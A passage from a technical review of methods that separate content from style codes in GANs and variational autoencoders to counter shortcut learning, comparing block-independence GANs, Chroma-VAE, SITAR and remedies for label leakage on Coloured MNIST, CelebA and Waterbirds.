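Timilsina and colleagues built a two-domain version of MNIST in which the first domain has coloured digits and the second has coloured backgrounds. The content is the digit. They gave each digit seven favoured colours out of ten. With probability 0.8, they draw an image's colour from its digit's favoured colours. Otherwise they pick one of the other nine digits at random and draw from that digit's favoured colours.

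A favoured colour therefore has a probability of 0.8/7 + 0.2 · 6/63 ≈ 13.3%, and a disfavoured one has 0.2 · 7/63 ≈ 2.2%. Colour carries about 0.24 bits of information about the digit, out of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten equally common digits. Guessing the digit from colour alone is right 13.3% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A classifier would gain little from this shortcut, so the dataset tests whether a method can separate dependent factors, not whether it can avoid relying on a strong shortcut.

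The main competitor is the *block-independence GAN*, which assumes that content and style are independent. For an ablation, Timilsina and colleagues also trained their own GAN without the orthogonality penalty. They measured image quality by FID, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. They measured diversity by LPIPS, the average perceptual difference between images with the same content code and different style codes. Finally, they used linear regression to predict the true content from the content code and the true style from the style code. The last two columns give the share of variance explained:

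| | FID | LPIPS | Content from content code | Style from style code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-independence GAN | 26.25 | 0.269 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Differential independence without the penalty | 27.45 | 0.267 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Differential independence with the penalty | 23.80 | 0.332 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The penalty improves the style code much more than the content code, as the theorem predicts. Allowing the codes to be dependent isn't enough by itself, since the GAN without the penalty does worse than the block-independence GAN on all four measures.

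None of these measures directly tests whether each code excludes the other code's factor. The regressions test only whether each code contains its own factor. If the style code leaks digit information, the LPIPS score can even improve, because changing the style code then also changes the digit and the images differ more. The generated images are better evidence. With a fixed style code and six different content codes, only the GAN with the penalty kept the colour consistent.

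The results were similar on animal faces, where the content is the pose and the style is the breed. Given one style code and different poses, the block-independence GAN produced a lion, a wolf and a leopard. The new method produced a tiger and a leopard without the penalty, but the same animal each time with the penalty. When redrawing an animal from one domain in the style of another, the new method had an FID of 7.1, compared with 10.5 for the block-independence GAN.

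Timilsina and colleagues did not train a classifier on the content code or test one under correlation shift, so their evidence doesn't establish that the method removes a shortcut. Using the method for classification would also take extra work, because a GAN turns codes into images but doesn't turn images into codes. To get the codes of a real image, they search for codes that reproduce it.

### Isolating the shortcut in part of the code

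Chroma-VAE, the 2022 method by Yang and colleagues, uses class labels but no style labels or domains. It exploits their finding that a small code tends to keep the shortcut:

1. Train a variational autoencoder whose code has two parts, and reconstruct each image from both.
2. At the same time, train a classifier on the first part only. The shortcut should end up there.
3. Discard the first part and train a new classifier on the second, which contains what else the decoder needs to reconstruct the image.

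Yang and colleagues tested it on binary Coloured MNIST with a single training set in which colour matched the recorded label 90% of the time. On images with reversed colours, a nearest-neighbour classifier on the second part scored 72.4%, close to the 75% limit for a rule based on shape. ERM scored 17.8%, and the classifier on the first part scored 14.5%.

They also increased β, the weight of a term that pushes the parts of an autoencoder's code towards independence, but accuracy on reversed colours fell to 62.8% at β = 10 and 49.4% at β = 100. They suggest that the autoencoder can't separate digit from colour because both are correlated with the label, and so with each other. However, accuracy on images with the training correlation fell by about the same amount, to 63.1% and 50.6%. If more colour had entered the second part, the gap between the two accuracies should have widened. A strong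 penalty more likely removed information in general, including information about the digit.

Chroma-VAE has no penalty to keep the shortcut out of the second part. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) report in *Shortcut Invariance* that most of its robustness disappears when logistic regression or a small neural network replaces the nearest-neighbour classifier. They attribute this to the shortcut remaining in the second part at a smaller scale. If the digit is stored as ±1 and the colour as ±0.1, colour hardly affects which images are nearest neighbours, but logistic regression can give it a weight ten times larger. Chroma-VAE therefore achieved stable accuracy with one type of classifier, but did not produce a content code free of the shortcut.

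The method also relies on a compact shortcut and a good autoencoder. On chest X-rays from two collections, it raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8% but lowered average accuracy from 85.0% to 59.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of modelling X-rays with an autoencoder.

### Noise along directions that predict the label

Pal and colleagues leave the shortcut in the code and try to make the classifier insensitive to it. Their method, SITAR, also trains a variational autoencoder with a classifier on its code:

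1. For each number zⱼ in the code, calculate vⱼ, the absolute value of its correlation with the label across the batch.
2. Add random noise to zⱼ with standard deviation α · vⱼ, so that the numbers most correlated with the label get the most noise.
3. Train the classifier to predict the label from the noisy code, and to give nearly the same output for the noisy and the clean code.

This penalises the classifier's derivatives, whereas Timilsina and colleagues penalise the generator's. If the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the code, Σ wⱼzⱼ, the average squared change due to the noise is α² · Σ vⱼ²wⱼ². The classifier can reduce this by putting less weight on any zⱼ with a large vⱼ. For more general classifiers, Pal and colleagues prove that small noise penalises the squared derivative with respect to each zⱼ in proportion to vⱼ², and adds a term for curvature.

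The method assumes that the shortcut predicts the label better than any single number describing the content does. Binary Coloured MNIST meets this assumption because its label noise makes colour more predictive than shape, but the thousand red and green digits might not meet it. If one number in the code identified the digit, its correlation with the label would be 1, compared with 0.9 for colour, so the noise would suppress content more than style. An autoencoder may spread a digit's shape over several numbers that are each weakly correlated with the label, but this is not guaranteed.

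The table gives accuracy on binary Coloured MNIST with reversed colours, for training sets with different shares of images in the usual colour. *Learning from Failure*, like *Just Train Twice*, gives more weight to training images that another network finds hard:

| Usual colour in training | ERM | Just Train Twice | Learning from Failure | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8% | 56.3% | 58.5% | 69.9% |
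| 70% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 61.2% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

In the last row, colour always matches the recorded label, so the training data lack overlap and contain no evidence against the colour rule. SITAR succeeds because its assumption makes up for this missing evidence. If colour were the content and shape the style, the same procedure would suppress the content. Targeting the noise also matters, since adding equal noise to every part of the code didn't improve accuracy on reversed colours.

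Photographs are harder. Pal and colleagues removed all minority examples from CelebA and Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy:

| | Blond hair (style: sex) | Attractiveness (style: smiling) | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.5% | 15.3% | 23.9% |
| Chroma-VAE | 54.4% | 53.1% | 11.2% |
| SITAR | 58.9% | 61.0% | 31.0% |

The Chroma-VAE figures for the two CelebA tasks match those Yang and colleagues published, so differences in training may explain part of SITAR's lead there. On Waterbirds, 31.0% is the best of the three but worse than guessing, which would score 50% in every group. A background covers much of the picture and varies in many ways, so an autoencoder can't easily confine it to a few numbers.

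SITAR did much better on Waterbirds, scoring 87.3%, when it started from a pretrained network and the training set included minority examples. In that setting, ERM scored 72.6% and Just Train Twice 86.7%. On slides of tumour tissue from hospitals absent from the training data, SITAR scored 83.3% and ERM 81.6%, a difference smaller than SITAR's standard deviation of 2.1 points.

### Label information left in style codes

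Information about content can also leak into the style code. This matters to anyone who separates the codes to generate images, for example to repaint digits as extra training data. If the style code encodes the digit, changing the style can turn a three into an eight still labeled "three".

Many generative models try to keep the style code uninformative by giving it a standard normal distribution over the whole dataset. Bach and colleagues prove that this does not prevent the code from revealing the label. For example, if the style code is negative for every image of a 3 and positive for every image of an 8, it can still be exactly normal overall, yet its sign reveals the digit.

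Bach and colleagues also tested five models trained on MNIST by fitting a linear classifier to predict the digit from the style code. The classifier was 74% to 100% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Four of the models are standard autoencoders, and Bach and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary autoencoder's code is a poor substitute for one designed to hold only style. The fifth model is a better test because it has separate content and style codes. Clustering its content codes recovered the digits with 99.15% accuracy, but the linear classifier also predicted the digit correctly from every style code.

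The decoder used this information. When Bach and colleagues combined the content code of one digit with the style code of another, a separate classifier recognised 96.5% of the resulting images as the digit that supplied the style code. When they requested a particular digit and drew the style code from the normal distribution, only 16% of the images showed that digit.

They then tried several remedies that use the class labels, with a single training run each:

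| Remedy | Digit predicted from style code | Dependence between the codes within a class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0037 |
| Matching to a common distribution, as in the variational fair autoencoder | 46% | 0.0042 |
| MMD between each class and the normal distribution | 42.6% | 0.0043 |
| HSIC | 37% | 0.0041 |
| Gradient reversal | 21% | 0.0044 |
| Additional penalty on dependence within classes | 40% | 0.0016 |

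Gradient reversal removed the most label information, as measured by a linear classifier, but a stronger classifier might recover more. The first four remedies also left the dependence between the two codes within each class almost unchanged. If a generator draws the codes separately, that dependence must also be zero, or the generator will still produce combinations absent from the decoder's training data.

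Another option is to accept the leak and draw the style code from a distribution fitted to the requested class. On MNIST, this raised the share of correct digits from 16% to 97% without retraining. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the share of correct images was only 41% with this method, but 88% when style codes were reused from real images of the requested class.

When style and label are correlated, a correct style code predicts the label better than chance. A classifier given a style code that contains only the colour can reach 13.3% accuracy on the two-domain digits and 95% on the thousand red and green digits. Forcing either accuracy down to chance would remove style information from the code.
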